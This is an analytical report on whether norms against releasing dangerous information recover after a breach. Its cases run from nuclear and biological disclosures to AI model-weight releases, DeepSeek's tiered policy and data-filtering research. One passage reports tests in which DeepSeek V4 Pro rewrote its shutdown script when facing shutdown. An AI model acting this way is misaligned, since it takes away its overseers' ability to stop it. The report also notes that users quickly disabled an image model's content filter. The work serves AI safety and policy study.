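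The US government sued, and in March 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive* not to publish Morland's article. The order held for six months, but it bound only one publisher, and the lawsuit had drawn other amateurs to the subject. One of them, a computer programmer named Charles Hansen, described a similar design in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day because the secret was already out. *The Progressive* ran the article in November. Nobody went to prison, and Hansen later published a long book about the American arsenal.

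Abdul Qadeer Khan did far more damage by supplying equipment as well as information. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that helped to develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took designs home to Pakistan and ran its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also gave Libya a bomb design. Most countries had agreed to a norm against such transfers in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Pakistan had never joined the treaty and was not bound by it.

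In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February. Pakistan's president pardoned him a day later, but he spent five years under house arrest, and European courts convicted a few of his associates. These were light penalties for spreading nuclear weapons technology to three countries.

The norm recovered quite well. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to control sensitive exports and to outlaw help for non-state groups seeking such weapons. The main exporting countries had already set up supplier controls, through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The group has applied its rules unevenly, and in 2008 it exempted India from one of the most important.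 North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, but no other member left in the twenty years after the network's exposure.

Libya gave up its centrifuges years after buying them, and American aircraft carried the most sensitive parts to Tennessee. But investigators found that the network had also stored bomb designs as computer files, and they could not establish who else had copies, so governments could not recover the designs as they had the machines.

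### Experiments with viruses and DNA

Biology provides the best-known case of successful restraint. In the early 1970s scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

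Berg's group had an easier task than Szilard did because only laboratories that had mastered a new technique could do the experiments, and the group asked them to postpone the work for a limited time, not to hide results they already had. A later breach could also be corrected. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the authorities had not yet certified, so they destroyed the resulting material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

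The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began after the experiments were finished. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the papers without the details someone would need to repeat the work. Vetted researchers would receive the full versions, but nobody set up a workable system to vet them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence and then granted it. Both papers were published by the end of June.

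Flu researchers limited their experiments more successfully than their publications. In January 2012, leading laboratories agreed to stop these experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The US government suspended funding for similar experiments from 2014 to 2017. These measures could not undo what the two papers had already revealed, but they slowed further results.

### Horsepox

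Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Only two laboratories officially hold the virus. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta, built its extinct relative horsepox from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The American company Tonix paid for the work as a step towards a vaccine. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) says the same techniques are directly applicable to recreating smallpox.

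News of the experiment spread in stages, and critics could not stop it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans described the work at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and *Science* made the story widely known that July. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether publishing the method was a case of the unilateralist's curse. A single team could publish it whatever other virologists thought. But honest misjudgement may not fully explain the decision, because a company that hoped to sell a vaccine had paid for the work.

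The curse can also apply to journals, because authors can keep submitting a paper until one accepts it. The two rejections may have had nothing to do with security, but if each journal had an independent 20% chance of accepting a hazardous paper, authors who tried three would have a 49% chance of publishing. Breit avoided this problem in 1940 by getting the editors to rely on one committee.

Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say the horsepox experiment showed that synthetic biology could probably be used to make any virus. If that was already true, people responsible for biosecurity needed to know it, but a general warning would have required much less detail than a method. According to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), publicity added to the risk because press reports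 explained the implications of the published methods to a much larger audience. Critics who raise the alarm about a disclosure also draw attention to it.

Nobody punished the researchers, who had broken no law. American oversight of such work is mostly a condition of federal funding, so it had little power over a Canadian laboratory with a private sponsor. *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) uses the case as an example of this wider gap in oversight.

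In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had also synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, complains that hardly anyone seemed to notice. Vaccinia is the basis of the smallpox vaccine and many laboratories already had it, which makes the silence less alarming. But the silence suggests that the earlier protests had left no strong expectation that companies should justify such work. Routine synthesis of harmless relatives would also train more people in methods that apply to smallpox.

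### Three early AI models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it published a much smaller version and released larger ones in stages. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the full model and would publish his copy. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His decision delayed the release of a replication by roughly two months, until Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their own in August. Theirs had cost about $50,000 in computing.

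OpenAI released its own full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release was somewhat useful because it gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI did not fully control when it ended. OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, only through hosted access, which also allowed it to charge users. In 2021 a volunteer group that Leahy had helped found published smaller open models of the same kind.

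In October 2022, Stability AI and Runway disagreed over the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model they had both worked on that generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI had publicly released version 1.4 in August and was holding back 1.5 while it looked for ways to reduce misuse. Runway, whose researcher had helped create the model, published 1.5 itself on Hugging Face. In a notice posted there in *Legal issue(s)*, staff member julien-c wrote that Stability AI had asked the site to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

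Stability AI's position was weak because the existing licence let anyone share versions derived from the earlier releases. Version 1.4 was also already public, and users had quickly learned to turn off its filter against sexual images, so keeping 1.5 private would have prevented only the additional harm from a somewhat better model.

Stability AI was more careful with its next model, filtering sexual images out of the training data. It released this model, version 2.0, in November, barely three months after the original (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*). Users protested the change. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that the company's head, Emad Mostaque, answered that no critic could explain why a model should contain both sexual content and images of children.

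The older version stayed in use anyway. In late 2023 Stanford researchers found that its training data included links to images of child sexual abuse, and they called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the data's publisher deleted more than 2,000 suspect links, and that Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still there. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. It came nearly two years after the model's release. In the forum thread aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, users discussed the missing page, and one pointed out that another account still hosted the same content.

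In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of text models, to approved researchers only, under a noncommercial licence. Within about a week someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests but stood by its approach, saying in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that the approach balanced responsibility and openness.

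Everyone who held a copy of Meta's model could effectively decide to release it. If a thousand people have a file and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping it private, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. The figure of a thousand is invented, since Meta had not said how many researchers it approved. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*) that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because most of the public still had little access but every malicious actor who looked for the model could find it.

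Meta tried to contain the leak of LLaMA in March 2023. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have known the leak would happen. They asked what risks it had assessed and whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to publish (US Senate, 2023). The letter imposed no penalty. A week later, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described Meta's plans to open the next version to businesses, and in July Meta itself let the public download Llama 2.

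### Which losses led to better restraint

| Disclosure or activity | Who was in a position to go ahead | Who objected | Penalty | What happened next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission, 1939 | Two research groups | Szilard and his allies | None | American physicists withheld results from 1940 |
| Hydrogen bomb design, 1979 | Governments with the bomb, and skilled amateurs | US government | None, after a six-month court order | Officials kept their secrets; amateurs went on publishing |
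| Khan's centrifuges and bomb design, until 2003 | Insiders with designs and suppliers | Most governments | House arrest for Khan; convictions for some associates | Governments tightened export controls |
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Laboratories with the new technique | Leading researchers in the field | None needed, as no breach came to light | Safety rules replaced the pause |
| H5N1 methods, 2012 | Two research groups | US advisory board, at first | None | Researchers and funders paused some experiments |
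| Horsepox method, 2018 | Few teams, but any willing journal | Biosecurity experts | None | Tonix made vaccinia with little protest |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI and anyone able to replicate it | OpenAI, at first | None | OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed; others published similar models |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022 | Stability AI and Runway | Stability AI | None | Stability AI filtered version 2.0; copies of 1.5 remained |
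| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta and every approved researcher | Meta, then two senators | None | Meta published Llama 2 |

Punishment explains little of this pattern. Physicists restored restraint in 1940 without penalising anyone, and most members of the Khan network faced little punishment. Later restraint worked best where a few people controlled a step that others could not easily bypass. Journal editors controlled publication in 1940, exporting governments control many centrifuge parts, and research agencies can stop funding flu experiments. Stability AI had no control over Runway, and the journals that rejected the horsepox paper had none over *PLOS One*.

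These people also had to agree that the next item was dangerous. By June 1940 most American physicists agreed, and after 2003 nearly every government did. No similar agreement followed the early AI releases, which caused harm but no disaster that the industry accepted as a reason to stop. Many developers concluded that OpenAI had been too cautious about GPT-2.

Nine cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are not independent, because Szilard's first failure helped him improve the plan that Breit later carried out. Weart also considers the self-censorship of 1940 unique because the world war was such an unusual influence. The cases support the narrower conclusion that the disclosure of one item does not by itself prevent a community from protecting the next.

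### How much did materials and skills prevent?

Practical obstacles, and not only norms, limited the harm from these disclosures. Someone who knows how a hydrogen bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and a fission bomb to set it off. No weapons programme is known to have succeeded because of what *The Progressive* published. Libya bought whole shipments of parts but never built a working enrichment plant from them. Iran and North Korea did build such plants, but only after years of work by large state programmes.

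Much of the protection in the horsepox case came from the skill the work required. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, judge that making such viruses would remain technically challenging even after publication, which rules out some would-be attackers. This is consistent with Noyce and Evans's claim that no virus is out of reach, since an expert team can do things that an amateur cannot. But the barrier gets lower as more people learn the methods. Controls on materials also had gaps. Companies can screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, but *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warned in 2018 that the system did not cover most firms and could not reliably stop someone from assembling a dangerous virus.

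The AI models needed much less. Stable Diffusion ran on a graphics card that many gamers already owned. CyberScoop reported in March 2023 that adapting LLaMA for harmful tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill, though producing spam or disinformation would not. Within days, a programmer published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Within two weeks, a Stanford team trained the smallest into a chatbot for under $600. Stanford soon took its public demo offline because it gave false and offensive answers, but others could repeat the training. Because one skilled person can make a model usable for everyone else, a shortage of skill protects the public for a much shorter time than a shortage of plutonium does.

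These early models were also weak, which probably limited the harm more than anything else. GPT-2 could not have helped anyone much with a serious crime. Its history is good evidence of how developers behave when they disagree, but we can infer little from it about what would happen after the release of a dangerous model.

Nuclear secrecy failed repeatedly, but scarce materials limited the harm. The nuclear record therefore makes disclosure norms look more effective than they are. If a future model gave its users most of what they needed for an attack, a similar failure to prevent its release would do more harm.

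### Successful silence leaves little trace

A list of famous disputes also makes restraint seem to fail more often than it does, because a disclosure leaves a public record, such as an article, a lawsuit or a download page. Someone who decides to say nothing usually leaves no public record, and may have good reason to hide that there was anything to disclose.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that fission could produce an enormous explosion, and at first resolved to tell nobody. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did the same. They add that he changed his mind when war broke out and triggered Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues. Weart's account makes it doubtful that he triggered the project, because the French paper had already led another physicist, George Thomson, to warn the British government that spring. If so, Rotblat's silence kept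 nothing secret, though outsiders would have seen no difference if it had.

Historians learned the full story of the withheld fission papers only because the participants survived, kept their letters and gave interviews decades later. A company that shelves a dangerous model has little reason to open its archives, and former employees may have signed agreements not to discuss the model.

Publicly known cases could greatly overstate how often restraint fails. Suppose 80 of 100 dangerous discoveries stay private and 20 get out. If the public eventually hears about 5% of the successes and 90% of the failures, it will know of 4 successes and 18 failures. Restraint will seem to have failed 82% of the time, when the true failure rate is 20%.

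Observers can also overestimate how often prevention worked. A secret that appears safe may have leaked to a spy, as American bomb designs did in the 1940s. Other discoveries stayed private because they were useless or because their owners wanted to make money from them, so their secrecy isn't evidence that a norm worked. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies to an unreleased AI model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to keep closed.

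## Do later models give the norm another round?

A norm against releasing dangerous model weights can still restrain later releases after it has been broken. In 1940 American physicists kept new fission results private, although a French team had published an important one the year before. AI developers get this kind of second chance far more often, because the leading companies replace their best models every few months. A published model stays public, but its developer soon has to decide what to do with a stronger one.

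### Developers change their minds

DeepSeek's position changed within a year. When the company released the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the model's documentation mentioned no safety tests. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle and that the company would open even its most powerful models. The Russian article that reports this, АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, relies on retellings of the meeting, so his exact words are uncertain. But on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that lets it keep its most dangerous models private.

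Governments can also decide again with each new model. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and so must have found the risk acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the state already monitors people closely online and the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. But he thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could change Beijing's decision on a future model.

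A developer can also become more willing to release, as Meta did when it responded to the leak of LLaMA by publishing its successor. A later chance to follow the norm also matters less for model releases than for weapons use, because a developer that withholds its second model protects people only from what that model could do that the public one can't.

### How much later restraint can still prevent

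Suppose a developer builds three models of increasing ability. Misuse would cause 10 units of harm a year if the weakest were the most capable public model, 30 if the middle one were, and 100 if the strongest were. A developer that has published only the weakest can still prevent 90 of the 100 units by withholding the other two.

Suppose instead that the figures are 80, 90 and 100, because even the weakest model gives attackers most of what they need. Withholding every model after the first would then prevent only 20, even though there are as many later models as in the previous case.

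Which case is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of harm. For cyberattacks, the norm still seems to have a good deal left to prevent. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Yet Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro can help people find and exploit vulnerabilities but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. A model that could do so would give attackers a new capability, and withholding it would be worthwhile even after every release so far.

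Biological weapons might be different. If a published model gave a novice the help they needed with one difficult step, a stronger model might add little for that novice, though it could still help with worse pathogens. Nobody has measured how harm rises with capability for either cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a developer can't know in advance which release will remove most of the value of later restraint. Even if a release did this for cyberattacks, withholding models with stronger biological capabilities would still be worthwhile, provided the published model was weak in biology.

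### What a delay is worth

Even a model that somebody will eventually publish can be worth withholding for a while. Suppose public access to a capability causes harm $h$ each month, and an equivalent model would otherwise have become public $T$ months later. An early release then adds harm of

$$H = hT.$$

With $h=10$, a release adds 40 if a rival would have published an equivalent model four months later. If a norm would have kept all such models private for two years, the same release adds 240. Misuse continues after the four months or two years, but it would have happened anyway.

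Developers rarely know the delay $T$, but they can average over the possibilities. If there is a 50% chance that a rival publishes after four months and a 50% chance that the norm holds for two years, the expected delay is 14 months. The expected delay falls quickly as the number of rivals grows. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of publishing in any month, the average wait for the first release is 20 months with one rival, 4.4 months with five and 2.5 months with ten.

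Under the formula, a month of exposure does the same harm whenever it comes. Early months may well be worse, because defenders are unprepared. Suppose defenders need six months after a capability first appears in a hosted model to fix the weaknesses it exposes. Public weights would cause 10 units of harm a month before then and 2 a month afterwards. Holding the weights back for four months would prevent 40 units of harm, and two years would prevent 96. The first four months, a sixth of the two years, would provide over 40% of the benefit. A short delay is therefore worth having if defenders use it, though in this example extending it from four months to six would prevent another 20 units.

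Treating a rival's release as inevitable can also lead a developer to underestimate the exposure its own release adds. If two developers with equivalent models each believe the other will publish in four months, each concludes that publishing now adds only four months of exposure, so both publish. If both could have held back for two years, they have together added 24 months of exposure, though each counted only four. *Transformer* noted that DeepSeek's apparent lack of testing strengthened a similar argument in America: "If dangerous models are going to exist in the world, why not release another?" The argument is sound only if the rival would publish anyway. A developer that can influence its rival, or that its rival is watching, should use a larger $T$.

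An early release can also bring forward later models, since other developers can study the weights and train further models from them. Anything that slows development makes restraint more valuable. If American limits on computing power slow Moonshot's releases as much as the company fears, a rival that published an equivalent model early would add more months of exposure than it would now.

### How far open models trail closed ones

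The open-weight lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It gives a rough idea of how long a capability is available only through hosted access. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI used an index of many benchmarks to estimate the average lag at about three months. That estimate is now over a year old, and the lag may have changed.

The lag also does not measure $T$, because it runs from a closed model to the first open model that matches it. A developer deciding whether to publish open weights needs to know when the next open model of the same ability would appear. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, followed Moonshot's Kimi K3 by about a month. If the two are about equally dangerous, withholding Kimi K3 alone would have gained only that month, however long the lag behind the American companies was. The observed lag also comes from a period without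 an established release norm, so it can't show how long a norm would have held.

Average scores on general benchmarks can also mislead about a model's dangerous abilities. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* places DeepSeek V4 Pro in the top tier worldwide for overall performance. But Concordia AI compared it with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found the DeepSeek model's dangerous capabilities below both the open-weight and the closed frontier in all five areas it tested. Another model could be mediocre overall but unusually good at one dangerous task.

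In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and its American counterpart assessed Chinese models on cyber tasks. Webster reports that they rated the best recent models' offensive abilities as significantly behind the frontier. This assessment is more relevant to the danger of cyberattacks than a general index is, but it doesn't cover biology or manipulation. A comparison with models that companies have launched also leaves out the stronger ones they may be testing privately.

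### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Developers often defend releasing a model by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release decision. If DeepSeek withheld a model weaker than Kimi K3, criminals could download Kimi K3 instead, while researchers and companies that preferred DeepSeek's model would lose it. Counting all the harm a model could assist, including harm that would happen without it, would justify withholding nearly every model.

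When developers apply the comparison repeatedly, they create a moving baseline, a standard that loosens each time someone publishes a stronger model. Suppose 100 is the level at which a model could guide a novice through a serious attack, and the strongest public model is at 90. A developer releases a model at 92, which adds only 2. A rival then compares its model with that one and releases it at 94. Three more releases, each adding 2, bring the public level to 100. A rule that allowed increases of up to 3 would have permitted all five releases.

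The error comes partly from comparing benchmark scores instead of assessing marginal harm. Each release raises the score by 2, but if 100 really is the level at which novices can succeed, the last release adds far more harm than the first. An assessment of marginal harm would identify that release, but tests may be too imprecise to show the difference between models. If each model's score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.2, and a real increase of 2 will usually look like noise. All five developers could then honestly report that they had found no significant increase over existing models.

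One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed for a time. If no release could exceed the original 90 by more than 3, developers could publish the model at 92 but not the one at 94. Another remedy is a red line at 97, which would stop the fourth release and leave a margin for errors in testing. Both remedies require someone to decide what the numbers mean, which is much harder for a model's danger than for a missile's range.

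A red line also loses much of its purpose once somebody crosses it. If a rival publishes a model at 102, other developers protect few people by withholding models at 98. They could still agree on a higher line, perhaps at the level where a model could complete an attack without human help. Several lines at increasing levels of danger would suit a succession of models better than a single line, because developers could still defend the next line after one was crossed.

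### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 combines a moving baseline with a red line. The company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model of the time and with the leading closed ones. It makes separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, which is sensible because an average could hide one dangerous ability.

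A model in the lowest tier, L1, is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish its weights under standard procedures. An L2 model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the closed frontier. Before publishing its weights, DeepSeek must analyse the model against its red lines, reduce the risks, test it without external guardrails, consider a staged release and get the approval of its ethics committee. L3 begins at the closed frontier and has the strictest condition, the documented safety margin below the red lines.

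According to the Russian business magazine Inc., if DeepSeek can't show that margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. It could still offer the model through its own website.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members and that DeepSeek keeps its safety evaluators organisationally independent of the teams managing releases. Future releases will come with a statement of the risks evaluated and the reasons for publishing. This is a large improvement on V3.2 and compares well with the industry's past practice. The Bulgarian news site Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

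But outsiders would struggle to check an L3 decision. DeepSeek documents the safety margin internally and has not committed to publishing the full analysis. Its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and have no fixed numerical limits. The same people might judge the same margin differently if a competitor were about to launch, and outsiders would be unable to tell.

The tests without external guardrails matter because anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without those guardrails. Concordia AI ran shutdown tests in an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned but did not review or revise. When faced with being shut down, V4 Pro rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so these percentages may not carry over to ordinary use. Concordia also tested the model through an API, so its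 results don't cover copies that users have fine-tuned.

### Can a rival's release lighten the requirements?

DeepSeek's tiers depend on other companies' models, but one careless rival's release would not relax the rules for everyone at the same level. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese report that follows the document closely, a model is in L2 if it "reaches or exceeds" the strongest open-weight model, so a model that only equals a rival's new release stays in L2. The table applies this wording to invented scores in a single risk area.

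| DeepSeek's model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | What has happened | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 100 | Starting position | L2 |
| 90 | 90 | 100 | A rival publishes an equal model | L2 |
| 90 | 91 | 100 | A rival publishes a slightly stronger model | L1 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | Starting position | L3 |
| 100 | 80 | 105 | A closed developer launches a stronger model | L2 |

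So the suspicion is correct if the rival is slightly stronger, but not if it is equally capable. In practice these cases may be hard to tell apart, because test scores are uncertain and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement. A model that equals its rival could easily be classed as slightly weaker.

The last row is more worrying. A closed developer can move DeepSeek's model from L3 to L2 without anyone publishing weights. The public would still have no access to anything above 80, so releasing the model at 100 would be as dangerous as before. Yet DeepSeek would no longer need to document a safety margin. It would still have to do the red-line analysis and get the committee's approval, and the outcome would depend on how strictly the committee used the analysis.

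A model in the lightest tier, L1, is by definition weaker than one already public, so releasing it cannot raise the capability of the strongest public model. If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy, that capability could rise only through L2 and L3 releases, all of which require a red-line analysis. Each of the five small steps in the earlier example would have needed one. But a single rival without such a policy could take those steps by itself, and DeepSeek could then release slightly weaker models as L1.

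Comparing models only with the strongest one also ignores who can run them. A model at 85 that runs on a laptop may give many more people a dangerous ability than a model at 90 that needs a data centre. Releasing the smaller model could therefore add more risk, but DeepSeek would still class it as L1 if judging only by capability.

A model that DeepSeek withholds today could fall into L2 and then L1 as other models overtake it. The policy is therefore likely to delay the release of most models, which may matter a good deal if stronger open models take two years to appear but very little if they take a month.

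### What other developers promise and what they withhold

Other developers compare their models with different things, and few have withheld a model for a stated safety reason.

| Developer | Stated rule for publishing weights | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A model at the closed frontier in any risk area needs a documented safety margin | Named no model as withheld when it announced the policy |
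| Moonshot | Open weights should not extend the frontier of cyber capability | Weakened a model's cyber skills and scheduled its release |
| Alibaba | None reported with its latest flagship | Launched the flagship without weights |
| Meta (2025) | No release of a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe | Held back its largest Llama 4 model, reportedly over performance |
| OpenAI (2025) | Risk must stay below a set level, even after hostile fine-tuning | Delayed gpt-oss for more tests, then published it |

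Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as saying it aims not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, and the best closed model scored 120 for cyber capability while the best open one scored 90, Moonshot could still publish a model that scored 119. DeepSeek would at least have to put such a model through its L2 procedure.

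Besides stating a rule, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody has independently verified the scores. The model still outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot was about to release more cyber capability than it had before, though less than it could have. Tencent likewise reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.

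Alibaba went furthest in practice, launching the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights, although Qwen is among the world's most downloaded open-weight families. Ding and Anderson connect the launch with a wider retreat from offensive cyber capabilities after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of such technology. They give no explanation from Alibaba, which could also have closed the model to earn more from hosted access. Alibaba has not abandoned open weights. TechNode reports that it released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in December.

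Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 set out two levels of concern. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the risk, and it would not release one that gave significant help towards a catastrophe. "Uniquely" implies a comparison with other tools, so a rival's release could move a model out of the more serious category. That April, Meta announced a very large model called Llama 4 Behemoth but did not release it, according to press reports because its performance was disappointing. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether Meta would withhold a successful model.

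The clearest case of a release delayed for safety is OpenAI's gpt-oss, the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it to allow more tests. OpenAI's researchers then fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" level of capability, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August. The fine-tuning was a harder test than switching off filters, and its main standard, the "High" level, did not depend on what rivals had published.

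However, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust that standard if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. These conditions make it less likely that OpenAI will loosen the standard in a series of small steps, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

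Some developers may release old models by habit, without testing whether they are dangerous. Yicai Global suggests that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could release the weights of its closed model Grok 4.6 once several newer versions are out, as it has done with earlier models. A delayed release adds little danger if stronger open models already exist by then, but if other developers have kept their models private, it would break with their restraint.

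DeepSeek has not yet faced the hardest decision under its own policy. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the company has not identified any model that will lose open access. Concordia AI's results would place V4 Pro in L1, because other open-weight models were stronger in every area tested. The L3 condition will matter only when DeepSeek has both a model that matches the best closed models in a dangerous area and customers who expect to download it.

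## Can a release be made less final, or misuse restrained afterwards?

DeepSeek's tiers, like its rivals' rules, determine whether a model's weights are published. A developer can't recall weights once it has published them, but it can influence what people do with them. For example, it can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or give defenders time to prepare. After release, websites can stop distributing the files and cloud companies can refuse to run them.

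### Staged access

In a staged release, a developer opens a model to a few outsiders, then to more people, and finally publishes the weights, which is the only stage it can't reverse. Z.ai first gave security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it then offered wider access through an API and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues see staging as a way to spot unexpected uses while the developer can still change the safeguards or the release plan.

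The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full if the risk would stay acceptable even after someone altered a copy. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, and a red-zone model stays private until the developer has evaluated it again. The framework also recommends a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models, so a capability acceptable behind an API may be too dangerous to publish.

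A developer could also stop before the last stage. Transformer suggests that some weights might one day be shared only with verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases are. But every verified user would hold a copy, and Meta's LLaMA leaked within about a week under a similar arrangement. A developer that fears a leak would do better to keep the weights on its own machines and let researchers study the model there.

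### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Training a model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned the material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words), using all the text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

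The filter first searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. About 92% of documents passed. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In another version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. This two-step filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models multiple-choice questions about topics such as virology, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models knew much less of the biology than the unfiltered one, and in one test format they did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

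Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Further training on harmless text also quickly undid the added safeguards they tested for comparison, but not the effects of filtering. Companies often retrain open models for ordinary purposes, so they could weaken an added safeguard by accident.

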